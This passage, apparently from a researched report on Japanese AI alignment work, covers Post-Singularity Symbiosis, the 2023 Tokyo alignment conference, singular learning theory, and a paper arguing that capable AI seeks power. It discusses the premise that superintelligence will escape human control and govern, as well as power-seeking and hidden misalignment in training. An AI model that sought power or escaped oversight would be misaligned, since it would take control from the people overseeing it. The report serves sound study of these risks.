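Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more spending on alignment and control. It doesn't necessarily promise equality, because Yamakawa accepts that humans could offer little to an all-powerful superintelligence. It aimed to find ways for people to keep some symbiosis or well-being even if control failed. The reader was thinking of a partly aligned superintelligence and of ways to avoid s-risks, which are outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale.

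The reply's point about equality is weak, since the announcement explicitly calls for equal coexistence. Its better point is that alignment comes in degrees. A fully aligned system would want what people want, but people might survive alongside one that gave their interests only a little weight. The Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so in the long run a machine that could use the rest could give up very little by sparing people and leaving the planet alone.

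But a machine that didn't care about people at all wouldn't make even that sacrifice. It might also want the Earth's resources before it could easily reach any others. And a machine with slightly wrong values might keep people alive in conditions they would hate. Someone still has to make sure the superintelligence cares about humans in roughly the right way, which is an alignment problem even if a wider range of values would be acceptable.

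The objection is therefore right that PSS needs some success in shaping what a superintelligence wants, but wrong that it needs the power to switch one off. Human labour and threats could at most buy time. How much PSS adds to ordinary alignment research depends on how likely partial alignment is, which neither Yamakawa nor his critics have estimated.

### The chapter within ALIGN

ALIGN opened its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter on 1 January 2026, giving the campaign a permanent organization. Yamakawa chairs its council, whose 13 other members work in fields including philosophy of law, phenomenology, the sociology of risk, neuroscience and wearable computing. The chapter's founding statement describes it as a successor to PSS and NAIA and invites researchers on AI immune systems and emergent machine ethics to join. The council had not yet written the chapter's mission.

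By April 2026 the chapter's news page listed only two developments since the launch, a new website and a logo, both on 1 March. Related research has continued. *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), from a group with members at ALIGN, Kyoto University and an Oxford institute, criticizes alignment by unilateral control and proposes a more collective approach. The group doesn't present the paper as the chapter's work, so it is weak evidence of what the chapter has done.

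### Is the premise Japanese?

In the manifesto's announcement, Yamakawa contrasts Western talk of "guardrails" and alignment with a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. Matsubara said he agreed to sign almost by reflex and traced this to reading *Astro Boy* as a child. Participants in the first dialogue compared a society of many AIs to the eight million gods of Shinto and thought it would be more stable than one ruled by a single superintelligence.

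These influences may help explain why the idea appealed to its Japanese supporters, but not the premise that control will fail, which Yamakawa took mainly from English-language writers. Yampolskiy has argued at least as strongly that superintelligence can't be controlled, without appealing to Japanese culture. The later theory also has foreign sources. *Emergent Machine Ethics* builds on Organic Alignment, an American proposal to model cooperation between AIs on cells and organisms, and on After Alignment, a critique of putting humans at the centre.

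Zeng, Zhao and colleagues in Beijing reached a similar position in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025). They argue that people can't simply impose their values on a superintelligence, and that humans and AI should shape the values of a "symbiotic society" together, which would require human values to change too. They expect superintelligence to ask for rights such as privacy, dignity and continued existence, and say there is no guarantee that it would live in harmony with people.

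Their method is to give AI empathy and a sense of self while humans can still control it, as one might teach a child. They cite the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming on good and evil, along with Descartes and research on how morality evolved in mammals. They don't cite Yamakawa's work, so they may have arrived at the idea independently.

Zeng and colleagues differ from Yamakawa most importantly over who has the final say. They want to combine symbiosis with control, keeping human oversight, fixed red lines and a "human-centered ultimate decision", whereas Yamakawa expects AI to govern in the end. The two groups use similar terms, but people would have to accept much more risk under Yamakawa's plan.

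Researchers in Canada were also asking what would follow AGI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a workshop that Duvenaud and colleagues held on 14 July 2025, the day before Yamakawa's first dialogue, on how civilization could reach an equilibrium after AGI. Yamakawa had proposed a research field more than a year earlier, so he was early to organize work on life after a loss of control, but neither the premise nor the hope of symbiosis was distinctively Japanese.

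## The 2023 Japan AI Alignment Conference and the cultural explanation

The Tokyo conference of 11 and 12 March 2023 was the clearest attempt to bring the English-language alignment agenda to Japan. Conjecture organized it with Araya, Kanai's company. Yamakawa, who had not yet proposed Post-Singularity Symbiosis, was on the programme with a talk on the life revolution and digital sapience.

The organizers had planned for 30 to 40 people, according to the *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*. At best, they hoped to start a conversation about alignment in Japan that would continue without them. More realistically, they hoped to meet two or three able researchers who wanted to work on the problem directly.

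The Long-Term Future Fund gave the conference $72,827. *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), includes the reasoning of Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application. He knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia, and he thought a meeting might persuade talented AI researchers to work on safety.

Parikh also had doubts. He was concerned about Conjecture's leadership and didn't know whether the event would give the company more influence. He also thought Conjecture might have held the conference anyway, in which case the grant could free its own money for something less useful. Because of these doubts, he estimated the grant's value at about a quarter of what it would otherwise have been. He also found the Japanese guest list hard to judge because he didn't know the Japanese AI scene.

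### Two days in Tokyo

The first morning was meant to give everyone the same basic knowledge. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023), Connor Leahy of Conjecture opened the meeting, and Tallinn and Kanai then discussed AI safety in the West and Japan. A half-hour introduction to alignment followed, and Japanese participants had another half-hour to present their own safety research. Participants then split into groups of five to ask about anything they hadn't understood.

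In the afternoon, Leahy and Yudkowsky took questions on the risks of AI. Participants then chose one of four subjects:

- interpretability
- the theory and philosophy of alignment
- whether current alignment methods are good enough for current systems
- policy, governance and building up the field

The second morning was set aside for talks by participants. Conjecture and Araya (2023) list talks by Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, Robert Long on whether AI could be sentient, and Richard Ngo on the arguments for expecting misalignment, as well as an introduction to AGI governance by Siméon Campos. In the afternoon, groups discussed research proposals, careers, funding and the future of AI safety in Japan.

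The exchange was therefore uneven. Japanese researchers spent most of the first day's shared sessions learning a subject the visitors already knew, although they could present whatever they liked on the second morning.

### What the conference achieved

Sixty-five people took part: 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The organizers had to turn some people away. They also lost some Japanese participants to a RIKEN event the same weekend, which they learned about only after sending the invitations. The grant came to about $1,500 for each of the 48 people who attended in person.

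In a survey after the conference, 91 per cent of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. Respondents rated networking the most valuable part. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they now knew more about alignment. Most respondents described a sense of urgency and wanted to direct their research towards alignment.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence. The organizers don't give the number of respondents, so 91 per cent could mean 59 people out of 65 or 10 out of 11. They ran the survey themselves, asked people to judge their own knowledge, and didn't report a later survey of who had changed their research.

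Western participants were less satisfied, and one said the conference hadn't helped at all. The organizers think people who already knew the subject probably made no progress on their research ideas. Some participants left without a concrete research agenda or any idea where to apply for funding.

In the weeks after the conference, Anneke Pogarell, Moon Nagai and other participants started a Slack channel called AI Alignment Japan, which soon had nearly 150 members. Some people began translating alignment texts into Japanese. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and Conjecture was talking to two others about research projects.

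The organizers described two possible futures that both fit this evidence. In World A, a few students and companies would talk about alignment for a while, but the conversation might not grow or add anything to the field. In World B, the conversation would grow and lead to valuable ideas or research.

At least the first half of World B seems to have happened. Conjecture told the Long-Term Future Fund that some Japanese attendees were thinking of founding an alignment organization. ALIGN fits that description, and Takahashi (2024) lists Kanai as its co-founder. Later annual conferences in Tokyo maintained the contact with foreign researchers.

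Some of this growth would probably have happened without the conference. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* traces regular meetings to the founding of AI Safety Tokyo, two months before the conference. The conference's contribution is clearest in the Slack channel and the job at Araya.

### A word that didn't translate

All the participants spoke English, though some were much less comfortable with it than others. The introductory talk was too fast and too technical, and people told the organizers they would have liked to hear more about the field's history. The organizers concluded that they should have used simpler language and Japanese slides, asked speakers to talk more slowly, and invited more bilingual guests who understood alignment.

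Participants spent a lot of time discussing how badly the word "alignment" translated into Japanese. The poor translation made it harder to grasp what a "misaligned" system would be, and the organizers thought it might also make it harder to build a community under that name. They had tried to prepare people by publishing a memo in English and Japanese on the difference between AI safety and AI alignment.

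Japanese writers often spell out the English word "alignment" phonetically, and spellings vary. Hayashi used *araimento* in a title in 2025, while WIRED Japan used *arainmento* in a headline in April 2023. Readers can't work out the meaning from either spelling. "Safety" is easier to understand but too broad, because it also covers breakdowns and misuse. A misaligned system could work perfectly and still pursue the wrong goal.

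The WIRED Japan headline also described the practice of alignment as coming from Japan. That description is odd if the article was about the conference, which seems likely because the magazine covered the event and interviewed Kanai.

Vocabulary can't be the whole problem, because translators had already put AI safety terms into Japanese. *Japanese translation of AI safety terms* is a glossary taken from the Japanese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its compiler hoped it would help people find online discussions of AI safety in Japanese, "if such things exist".

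A member of AI Safety Tokyo offered a different explanation in a discussion of *The best AI safety introductions for Japanese speakers*. The member thought that machine translation was already good enough, and that Japanese readers lacked a reason to think British and American views on AI were relevant to Japan. If so, translating more of the same texts would help little. A better introduction might start from a problem that Japanese companies or ministries already have.

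### Spirits in all things

The organizers thought the differences went deeper than language. On the surface, they wrote, Japan is more optimistic about technology than the West and expects to live in harmony with AI. More fundamentally, they believed that assumptions in Japanese thinking, inspired by Buddhism and Shinto (Japan's indigenous religion), lead people to conclude that a superintelligence will be conscious and aligned by default. They saw further evidence in how seriously Japanese researchers took machine consciousness.

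The only direct quotation is from an unnamed senior researcher at RIKEN, who said that "it is obviously impossible to control a superintelligence, but living alongside one seems possible."

This is close to the premise Yamakawa later gave for Post-Singularity Symbiosis. But it doesn't match the organizers' explanation very well. The researcher said that coexistence seemed possible, not that a superintelligence would be friendly by default, and didn't mention consciousness or religion in the quotation.

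Yamakawa had given a cultural explanation in 2017, when the Future of Life Institute suggested that Japan seemed more welcoming of automation and asked whether people there saw AI differently. He said that people in different countries have more in common than not, but that Japan was strongly influenced by the belief that spirits, or *kami*, dwell in all things. In that tradition, he said, the boundary separating humans from other living things, and from AI and robots, is relatively unclear. He thought this was why Astro Boy and Doraemon live in the same world as people.

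The idea is popular outside AI research too. Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, presents a version of it in *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*. He quotes Osamu Tezuka, the cartoonist who created Astro Boy, as saying that the Japanese don't separate humans from the world around them and so meet robots with "simply quiet acceptance". A reader of the organizers' report commented that many Astro Boy stories are about civil rights for robots and that rogue machines play only a small part.

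The cultural explanation doesn't fully account for why people expect a superintelligence to be friendly. Someone who believes that spirits live in all things might well accept that a machine could have a mind, but that mind wouldn't necessarily be kind, since people have minds and often harm one another. In *Robot Companions*, Gygi cites a study of Japan's earliest records which suggests that people had violent relations with the gods before they pacified them. A believer who took those records seriously might want to pacify a superintelligence before living with it, which is similar to wanting to align it.

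Yamakawa also called for early safety research in the same interview, so the belief doesn't necessarily make people complacent. He based his hope that a brain-like AI would share human values on its resemblance to the brain, not on *kami*.

### How old is Japan's love of robots?

Several scholars of Japanese robotics doubt that Japan's friendliness toward robots is ancient. Šabanović (2014) argues in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that government, industry and universities have worked for decades to present robots as a natural part of Japanese life. She calls the result an invented tradition, a recent practice that people come to regard as very old.

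Part of her evidence is that popular pictures of robots in 1930s Japan showed threatening machines arriving from abroad, while later robots were friendly. Shinto and Buddhism were already old by the 1930s, so religion alone can't explain the change.

The mechanical dolls of the Edo period (1600–1867) are another example. Exhibitors now often present them as the ancestors of modern robots, but the dolls had become fairly obscure by the twentieth century. People took a new interest in them in the 1960s, when the dolls helped counter the charge that Japan only developed other countries' inventions.

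By 2005 the state had a commercial reason to encourage this story, because the economy ministry wanted robots for the general public to become a major growth industry. At that year's World Expo in Aichi, which over 22 million people visited, about a hundred kinds of robot cleaned, gave directions and looked after children. The organizers put the old dolls at the entrance to the robot pavilion.

Šabanović also spent four months in 2005 at AIST, where Ichisugi later worked on whole brain architecture, and interviewed 25 researchers at 16 other laboratories. She saw roboticists connect their machines to local traditions. Each PARO, a robot seal that comforts elderly people, comes with a birth certificate naming Nanto City, a town known for silk and woodcarving. Its designer, Takanori Shibata, compared the care that goes into making it with the town's traditional crafts.

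Gygi, an anthropologist, makes a similar argument about religion. Historians know very little about early Shinto. Gygi traces the image of a peaceful nature religion in which all beings are equal largely to a group of Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, who wanted to reconnect national identity with an original faith. He thinks scholars who use this supposedly ancient belief to explain robots repeat the government's branding of Japan as a robot kingdom.

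Some of the standard examples look weaker once one knows the details. Factories in the early 1980s often held ceremonies to consecrate new robots, but stopped as robots became common. Scholars have also cited a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as evidence of Shinto attitudes, although it was a Buddhist machine. The people behind it told a journalist that it never forgot an anniversary, never made a mistake, and provided the service free.

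Even critics of the robot industry have accepted the religious explanation. In *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, Robertson criticizes publicity that makes robots look as agile and versatile as those in science fiction. Yet Gygi quotes a 2010 article by Robertson that attributes the Japanese view of robots as benevolent living things mainly to Shinto.

State support has mattered. Shibe and Tebble point out in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review of Robertson's book, that robotics depends on it. Promotion of robots continued around the time of the conference. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months in Japanese and British laboratories in 2022 and 2023, describes how the state, companies, media and universities present care robots as already safe and reliable.

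Gygi also looks at why people treat particular robots as if they were alive. An owner of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, saw it push its head through a paper screen and attributed this to a mischievous personality. The developers would have blamed a faulty sensor. The anthropologist Akinori Kubo, who studied AIBO owners, explained the owner's reaction by how the dog behaved around people and furniture, without assuming that Japanese culture sees everything as alive.

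In another case, a disabled person wept with joy because an android called ASUNA looked at them steadily. They felt comfortable because they knew it had no hidden intentions or judgements. The android appealed to them because it had no mind, which is nearly the opposite of the organizers' explanation for why machines seem benign to Japanese people.

The critics show that one can't trace present attitudes to old beliefs without considering companies, cartoons and ministries, but they haven't shown that culture is irrelevant. A tradition can be recent and still influence people, and a researcher who grew up with Astro Boy, as Matsubara did, may expect machines to be friendly whether or not the idea is ancient. The critics' evidence is also mostly about robots, and someone could enjoy a robot seal while fearing a superintelligence. Šabanović adds that international surveys have cast doubt on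 whether the Japanese public is unusually accepting of robots.

### Religion or profession?

Japanese researchers also disagree with one another. Takahashi thought physics might prevent a takeover by one machine, Nishigaki doubted that AI would surpass people at all, and the ministry's experts wanted developers to attend to control. An explanation based on shared Shinto and Buddhist assumptions would have to account for all of these positions, or at least for why those assumptions don't affect some people.

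The people at the conference differed by profession as well as by country. Conjecture invited the Western guests, who were alignment and governance researchers from groups such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Araya invited the Japanese guests from WBAI, RIKEN, universities and companies. Araya does research on consciousness and WBAI models its designs on the brain, so a Japanese group chosen this way would probably take machine consciousness seriously, whatever its members believed about spirits.

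The organizers were probably right that few Western researchers worked on the question in 2023. Parikh thought so too, and found it worrying. But the Long-Term Future Fund had also approved $10,840 for a workshop by Long on consciousness in AI systems. Long became interested in the subject through philosophy, which suggests that an academic background can lead people to it without the influence of Shinto.

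A fair comparison would be between Japanese and Western researchers in the same fields. Suppose 60 per cent of Japanese consciousness researchers expect people to be able to live alongside an uncontrolled superintelligence, and 20 per cent of Western alignment researchers do. Nationality, profession or both could explain the 40-point difference. If 55 per cent of Western consciousness researchers shared this expectation, profession would explain most of the difference, but if only 25 per cent did, the cause would more likely be something about Japan.

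Even that would not show that religion was the cause, because Japanese researchers also share schools, popular culture and government funding. Separating these influences would require comparing people within Japan. If religion matters, researchers who hold Shinto or Buddhist beliefs should expect coexistence more often than colleagues in the same field who don't. If childhood reading matters more, the difference should depend more on how much fiction about friendly robots they read as children.

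The survey should ask separately whether a superintelligence would be conscious, whether it would be benign and whether people could control it. The organizers combined the questions about consciousness and benignness, and the RIKEN researcher's remark was only about whether people could control a superintelligence and live alongside it.

The way researchers ask questions also affects the answers. Šabanović noticed that her being an English-speaking visitor prompted Japanese roboticists to explain what was Japanese about their work, although she found that they also discussed culture in other settings. The conference prompted such explanations more strongly because it started with a conversation on AI safety in the West versus Japan. Japanese interviewers would reduce this effect if they asked questions in Japanese and didn't mention national differences.

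Artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in software and machines, would be a good field to start with. AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023* (2023) announced a session and workshop in Sapporo on questions shared by artificial life and AI safety. Simon McGregor, Rory Greig and Chris Buckley organized it independently of AI Safety Tokyo. If foreign researchers in this field also tend to think about coexisting with machines, that tendency may come from studying living systems rather than from Japanese culture.

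Robotics needs more care, because a profession can also lead someone to religion. Masahiro Mori, a well-known Japanese roboticist, connected his work with Buddhism and its teaching that the Buddha-nature is in all things. But according to Schodt (2020) in *The Metaphysical Can Opener*, he came to Buddhism through his research, because building robots made him think about how the parts of a body relate to the whole and to the universe. In a survey taken at one moment, Mori's religion would seem to have shaped his robotics, so researchers would also have to ask which came first.

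Researchers could also follow the same people over time. Between 2015 and 2024, for example, Yamakawa lost his early confidence that AI could be controlled. If his cultural background stayed the same, it can't explain that change, though it may have influenced what he proposed in response.

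## The AI Alignment Network and its research

Takahashi's slides of 30 June 2024 give ALIGN's founding date as September 2024, which was then still at least two months away. His abstract for the same talk, in OIST's *WCCI 2024 AIガバナンス公開フォーラム* (2024), gives 2023. He probably meant September 2023 in the slides, although he may have been giving a planned date for registering the group as a legal body. By March 2025 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed ALIGN as a general incorporated association, a common legal form for Japanese non-profits.

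Besides Takahashi, Kanai and Yamakawa, ALIGN's leaders in 2024 were Yusuke Hayashi and Ippei Fujisawa, a physicist who works on AI at Araya. Hayashi also trained in physics. According to *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile from the Tokyo art and technology centre CCBT, he noticed as a graduate student that many physical models leave out the observer. Later, at the Bank of Japan, he found that nobody had a sound account of how citizens and companies make rational decisions.

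ALIGN's first outside adviser was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States. By June 2025 it had added David Dalrymple, who leads a programme on mathematically robust AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. Hayashi put the membership at more than 290 by then, up from about 100 active members a year earlier, though the later figure may include inactive members.

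The group's first objective was to make alignment a normal part of public discussion, research and policy in Japan within 18 months. It ran study groups and, with JSAI, a contest for scenarios of a future with superintelligence. Takahashi announced an introductory course for 10 July 2024, which he called the first alignment course in Japanese.

Most of the webinars had speakers from abroad. AI Alignment Network's *#4 Dr. Ryan Kidd on the State of AI alignment field building* (2024) was advertised as including advice on building the field in Japan from Kidd, a co-director of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The audiences were small, with 14 people signed up for Kidd's talk and 66 for Dalrymple's, according to *ALIGN Webinar #11 with David Dalrymple (davidad)*. ALIGN planned to put Kidd's talk on YouTube, so more people may have watched it later.

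ALIGN is short of money and relies on volunteers and graduate students for part of its work. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* lists it among groups that can't afford to meet the demand for their activities. ALIGN accepts donations earmarked for its Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter and names Yamakawa and the company bitgrit as the chapter's founding supporters.

Hayashi also explained in his June 2025 slides why a group with so little money might still be useful. He thought Japan wasn't even in the race to build AGI. But researchers can study alignment without access to the internals of the most advanced systems, and he pointed out that OpenAI had invited outsiders to test the safety of its o3 model before release. He also thought that alignment always raises the question of whose values count, and that the United States and China might put their own values first. ALIGN's ambition is much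 more modest than that of WBAI, which had hoped to build AGI itself.

### Aligning a society as well as a model

Takahashi divides alignment research along two lines: whether it deals with existing or future AI, and whether it deals with one system or a whole society. This gives four areas:

| | Existing AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| One system | (a) Match the system to the shared intentions and values of its developers and users, and prevent misuse | (c) Control more capable and autonomous systems and match their behaviour to human values |
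| Society | (b) Build a harmonious society of humans and AI | (d) Build a harmonious society of humans, AI and AGI |

Most of the familiar English-language work, such as evaluations and learning from human feedback, belongs in the top row. Takahashi adds the bottom row because AI keeps changing and doesn't work in isolation.

At the same forum, Satoshi Kurihara, then president of JSAI, gave flash crashes as an example of the second reason. In a flash crash, trading programs sell because the price is falling, which makes it fall further and triggers more sales. Each program may be doing exactly what its owner asked. Testing them one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because it comes from how they respond to one another. Kurihara was also concerned about unexpected behaviour in large formations of autonomous drones.

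The weak point is that "harmonious" is hard to measure. Developers can compare a model's answer with the one its users wanted, but they can't judge harmony by peace alone, because a society might be peaceful only because nobody dares to object. Until somebody says what to measure, areas (b) and (d) are closer to hopes than to research problems. Hayashi and Yamakawa have tried to supply a measure, using a Japanese theory of how groups come to share beliefs.

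ALIGN's leaders have long been interested in societies of machines. Takahashi's 2018 paper on machine intelligence and Yamakawa's work on peace among AI agents both predate the network. People abroad also work on the social side of AI. AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #6 Evan Hadfield on AI and Democracy* (2024) announced a talk on how the Collective Intelligence Project tries to understand the conflicting values of different groups.

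### What a learning coefficient measures

ALIGN's work on single models uses singular learning theory, which Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. Much of classical statistics assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions, which is false for neural networks.

A two-parameter model shows why this matters. Suppose it predicts y = a·b·x, and the right answer is always 0. In suitable units, its error is a²b², which is 0 whenever a or b is 0, so its best settings form a cross. An ordinary, or "regular", two-parameter model has one best setting, and its error near that point looks like a²+b².

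The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room there is near the best settings. As a small error threshold ε shrinks, the volume of settings with an error below it shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. Hayashi presents ε as a water level, so that λ describes how quickly the flooded volume grows as the water rises.

For the regular model, the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. For the singular model, within the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, the area is 4√ε·(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The logarithm changes so slowly that √ε decides the exponent, and λ is ½. The difference soon becomes large:

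| Error below | Share of the square, regular model | Share of the square, singular model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

A regular model with d parameters has a coefficient of d/2. The coefficient of a singular model can be much lower, so a network with billions of parameters may behave like a far simpler one.

Watanabe's theory also predicts which settings a learner will favour. After n examples, the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy, which is roughly nL + λ ln n, where L is the region's average error per example. Suppose a simple region has an error of 0.30 and a coefficient λ of 2, and a complex one has an error of 0.28 and a coefficient of 10. After 1,000 examples, the complex region's better fit lowers its free energy by 20 relative to the simple region's, but its higher coefficient raises it by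 55, so the learner favours the simple region. The two are level at about 3,200 examples, after which the learner favours the complex region.

The learner's behaviour can therefore change suddenly, even though the data arrive steadily. Alignment researchers hope to detect such changes in real networks, because a new ability or a new way of solving a problem might appear at that point.

The example also shows how a network could change without anyone noticing. While a is 0, training can change b to any value without affecting any of the answers. If a later changes slightly, the effect on the answers depends on the value b has reached. The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, an interview with two researchers in the field, presents such hidden changes as a possible way for dangerous misalignment to go unnoticed.

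### From Japan to Melbourne and back

Neural networks were among Watanabe's original reasons for developing the theory, but for years few people outside Japan worked on it. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne, recalls that the community was mostly Watanabe, his students and a few collaborators. When he first opened Watanabe's book, the claim that geometry is useful for statistics seemed crazy to him, and he put the book away. He came back to it because he wanted to use the mathematics he knew to understand deep learning.

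Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in AI risk, wrote to Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute to alignment. Murfet at first replied that it could contribute nothing useful, but by mid-2023 he had changed his mind. He proposed studying how structure forms in a network during training, much as a developmental biologist studies an embryo. He, Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden turned this into a programme called "developmental interpretability".

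Murfet worries most about methods that align a model by changing its training data. Reasoning and planning help explain a great deal of data, so a network may learn them deeply, while the good behaviour that developers add near the end of training may be shallower. In unfamiliar situations, the model could then lose the good behaviour but keep its ability to reason and plan. He thinks singular learning theory might show which patterns a network has learned more deeply, but in 2024 he described this as a hard problem that researchers were still working on.

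The programme needed a version of the coefficient that researchers could estimate for one trained network, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) supplied it. Researchers sample settings near the trained one and measure how quickly the error rises. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) then tracked the coefficient during a language model's training and used it to divide the training into stages. Some of the money came from the English-speaking safety movement. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Zach Furman, a contributor to *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024), and also paid for the 2023 Tokyo conference.

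Contact with Japan began early, in November 2023, when Murfet invited the Japanese statistician Naoki Hayashi (not ALIGN's Yusuke Hayashi) to a conference on developmental interpretability. His talk, *Singular Learning Theory of Interpretable Parameter Restriction* (2023), was about models with parameters restricted to make them easier to interpret. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (June 2024), a survey of the mathematics, included a section on alignment that cited the new work abroad.

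By then ALIGN had its own project. Yusuke Hayashi had a paper under review on which structures transformers, the type of network behind current language models, discover in their data, and when. Takahashi's slides describe the method as tracking the "global" learning coefficient at each step of training. This is puzzling because the global coefficient, as usually defined, belongs to the model and the task as a whole, so training wouldn't change it. The local coefficient changes as training adjusts the network's parameters. Hayashi may have used a different definition, or Takahashi may have simplified the method for the slides.

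A year later he was teaching a refined version of the local coefficient, which measures single components of a transformer. He said that nobody can work out the necessary formulas exactly for the networks companies use, and that it's difficult even for toy models.

A more basic doubt is that most of the theory describes a Bayesian learner, which tracks how probable every possible setting is, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which moves one setting downhill a little at a time. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) acknowledges that the two needn't find the same settings, but reports that the theory has been a useful guide in experiments. *Embryology of AI* mentions sudden changes found in models with up to 7 billion parameters. A sceptic who tested the method concluded in the forum post *When does the local learning coefficient track circuit* that the strongest claims for the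 coefficient as a stand-alone detector of new circuits are "basically a mirage".

These positions are compatible. A drop or rise in the coefficient can show that something in the network changed, but not what the network learned or whether it is dangerous. Researchers would still have to examine the network's internals to find that out. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) is an attempt to combine the theory with methods for doing so.

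Work in Japan now also draws on the foreign research. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites the papers on the local and refined coefficients that alignment researchers wrote abroad. Its acknowledgements credit Joe Suzuki of the University of Osaka with suggesting the topic and Watanabe with the learning coefficient. The original mathematics is Japanese, but the question about alignment and the tools for measuring large networks came mostly from abroad, and ALIGN took up the combination.

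### Would a curious machine seek power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that a very capable machine could seek power out of curiosity and to keep its options open, even if this brings no immediate reward. This would be in addition to the usual explanation, instrumental convergence, in which power is a means to an end.

They start with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives each a weight that depends on the evidence so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them. Nobody could run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many environments. Self-AIXI, which a group including Hutter published in 2023, is closer to a practical learner. It predicts its own future behaviour and improves on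 it from experience, so it doesn't have to search through every possible plan.

The other ingredient is empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. Technically, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and its future states. If a robot can reliably reach any of four rooms, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If nothing it does makes a difference, its empowerment is zero.

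Exact empowerment is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers use an approximation, variational empowerment. In the paper's central equation, variational empowerment equals true empowerment minus a gap, which measures how much the agent's expectations about its own actions differ from the best possible policy. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches AIXI's and the gap falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal AI maximizes empowerment, and that it gains control as it improves at its task.

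This conclusion is stronger than the equation supports. Closing the gap makes the approximation accurate, but it doesn't increase true empowerment. If a machine earns its full reward by walking into the locked cell and staying there, the best policy is to do that. A machine that learns this policy perfectly closes the gap but ends up with no control.

The paper's own example has a similar problem. An agent chooses between two regions that give the same short-term reward, one with many options and one with few. An agent that seeks empowerment picks the region with many options because it might discover valuable strategies there. But an agent that pursued only long-term reward would pick it for the same reason, so the example still treats power as a means to an end.

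The rule for choosing actions also seems to have a sign error. It subtracts λ·ln(π*/ζ) from an action's score, where π* is the chance that the best policy takes the action and ζ is the chance that the agent currently gives it. (This λ is a weight, unrelated to the learning coefficient.) If π* is 0.8, ζ is 0.2 and λ is 1, the rule subtracts 1.39 from the score of an action that the agent should take more often. The main text makes λ positive, but one passage in the appendix makes it negative, which the rule needs in order to work as described.

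Hayashi and Takahashi also explicitly assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate empowerment. They ran no experiments.

A narrower version of the claim still looks right, and it matters for safety. Developers sometimes give a learning system a bonus for exploring or for reaching states where it has more control, because otherwise it may settle too early for a poor strategy. A system with such a bonus would value control for its own sake. Hayashi and Takahashi warn that this applies even to an AI scientist whose only goal is to find the truth. Takahashi works on similar systems at RIKEN.

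In his 2025 slides, Hayashi described a dilemma for AGI developers. An agent can't reach AIXI's level without maximizing empowerment, so developers have to make it more autonomous, and a more autonomous agent is less likely to follow its user's instructions. But AGI doesn't have to be optimal in every computable world. People solve a broad range of problems without approaching AIXI's level, and a machine could too. The trade-off between autonomy and obedience may be real, but Hayashi's argument doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

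The paper tries to connect three lines of research from abroad. Hutter's circle developed AIXI, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment in a 2005 paper, and American researchers had already studied power-seeking mathematically. The work of connecting them was done in Japan, with partial support from a RIKEN initiative. Also in Japan, Takahashi had written in 2018 that autonomous agents would seek resources that improve their predictions. Dalrymple and Yamakawa commented on the draft, and Hayashi presented the paper to AI Safety Tokyo.

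### Sharing beliefs with a superintelligence

ALIGN's work on whole societies is based on collective predictive coding, a theory proposed in 2023 by Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University, who studies how robots could develop language. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and corrects itself when it is wrong. Taniguchi extends this to groups, proposing that a community forms its language and shared beliefs as if it were one learner trying to predict what all its members experience.

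Members of a group can agree on a name for something without seeing what the others see. Suppose two robots look at the same object from different sides, and one suggests "bowl" while the other is using "cup". If "bowl" fits the listener's own view better than "cup", the listener always switches. If "bowl" fits half as well, it switches half the time. The robots take turns to speak, and each suggests names in proportion to how well they fit what it sees. This is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard statistical procedure. Over many rounds, the names that fit both views come up most often, as they would if a single robot had seen both sides.

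In 2024 Hayashi and Yamakawa were preparing a study that applied this to a society of humans, AIs and a superintelligence. According to Takahashi's slides, they aimed to find out whether such a system has stable solutions and under what conditions. They planned to measure the society's overall state by its variational free energy, which is lower when shared beliefs predict everyone's observations well without being too complicated. If every member's adjustments lower this number, the society should settle into a stable state.

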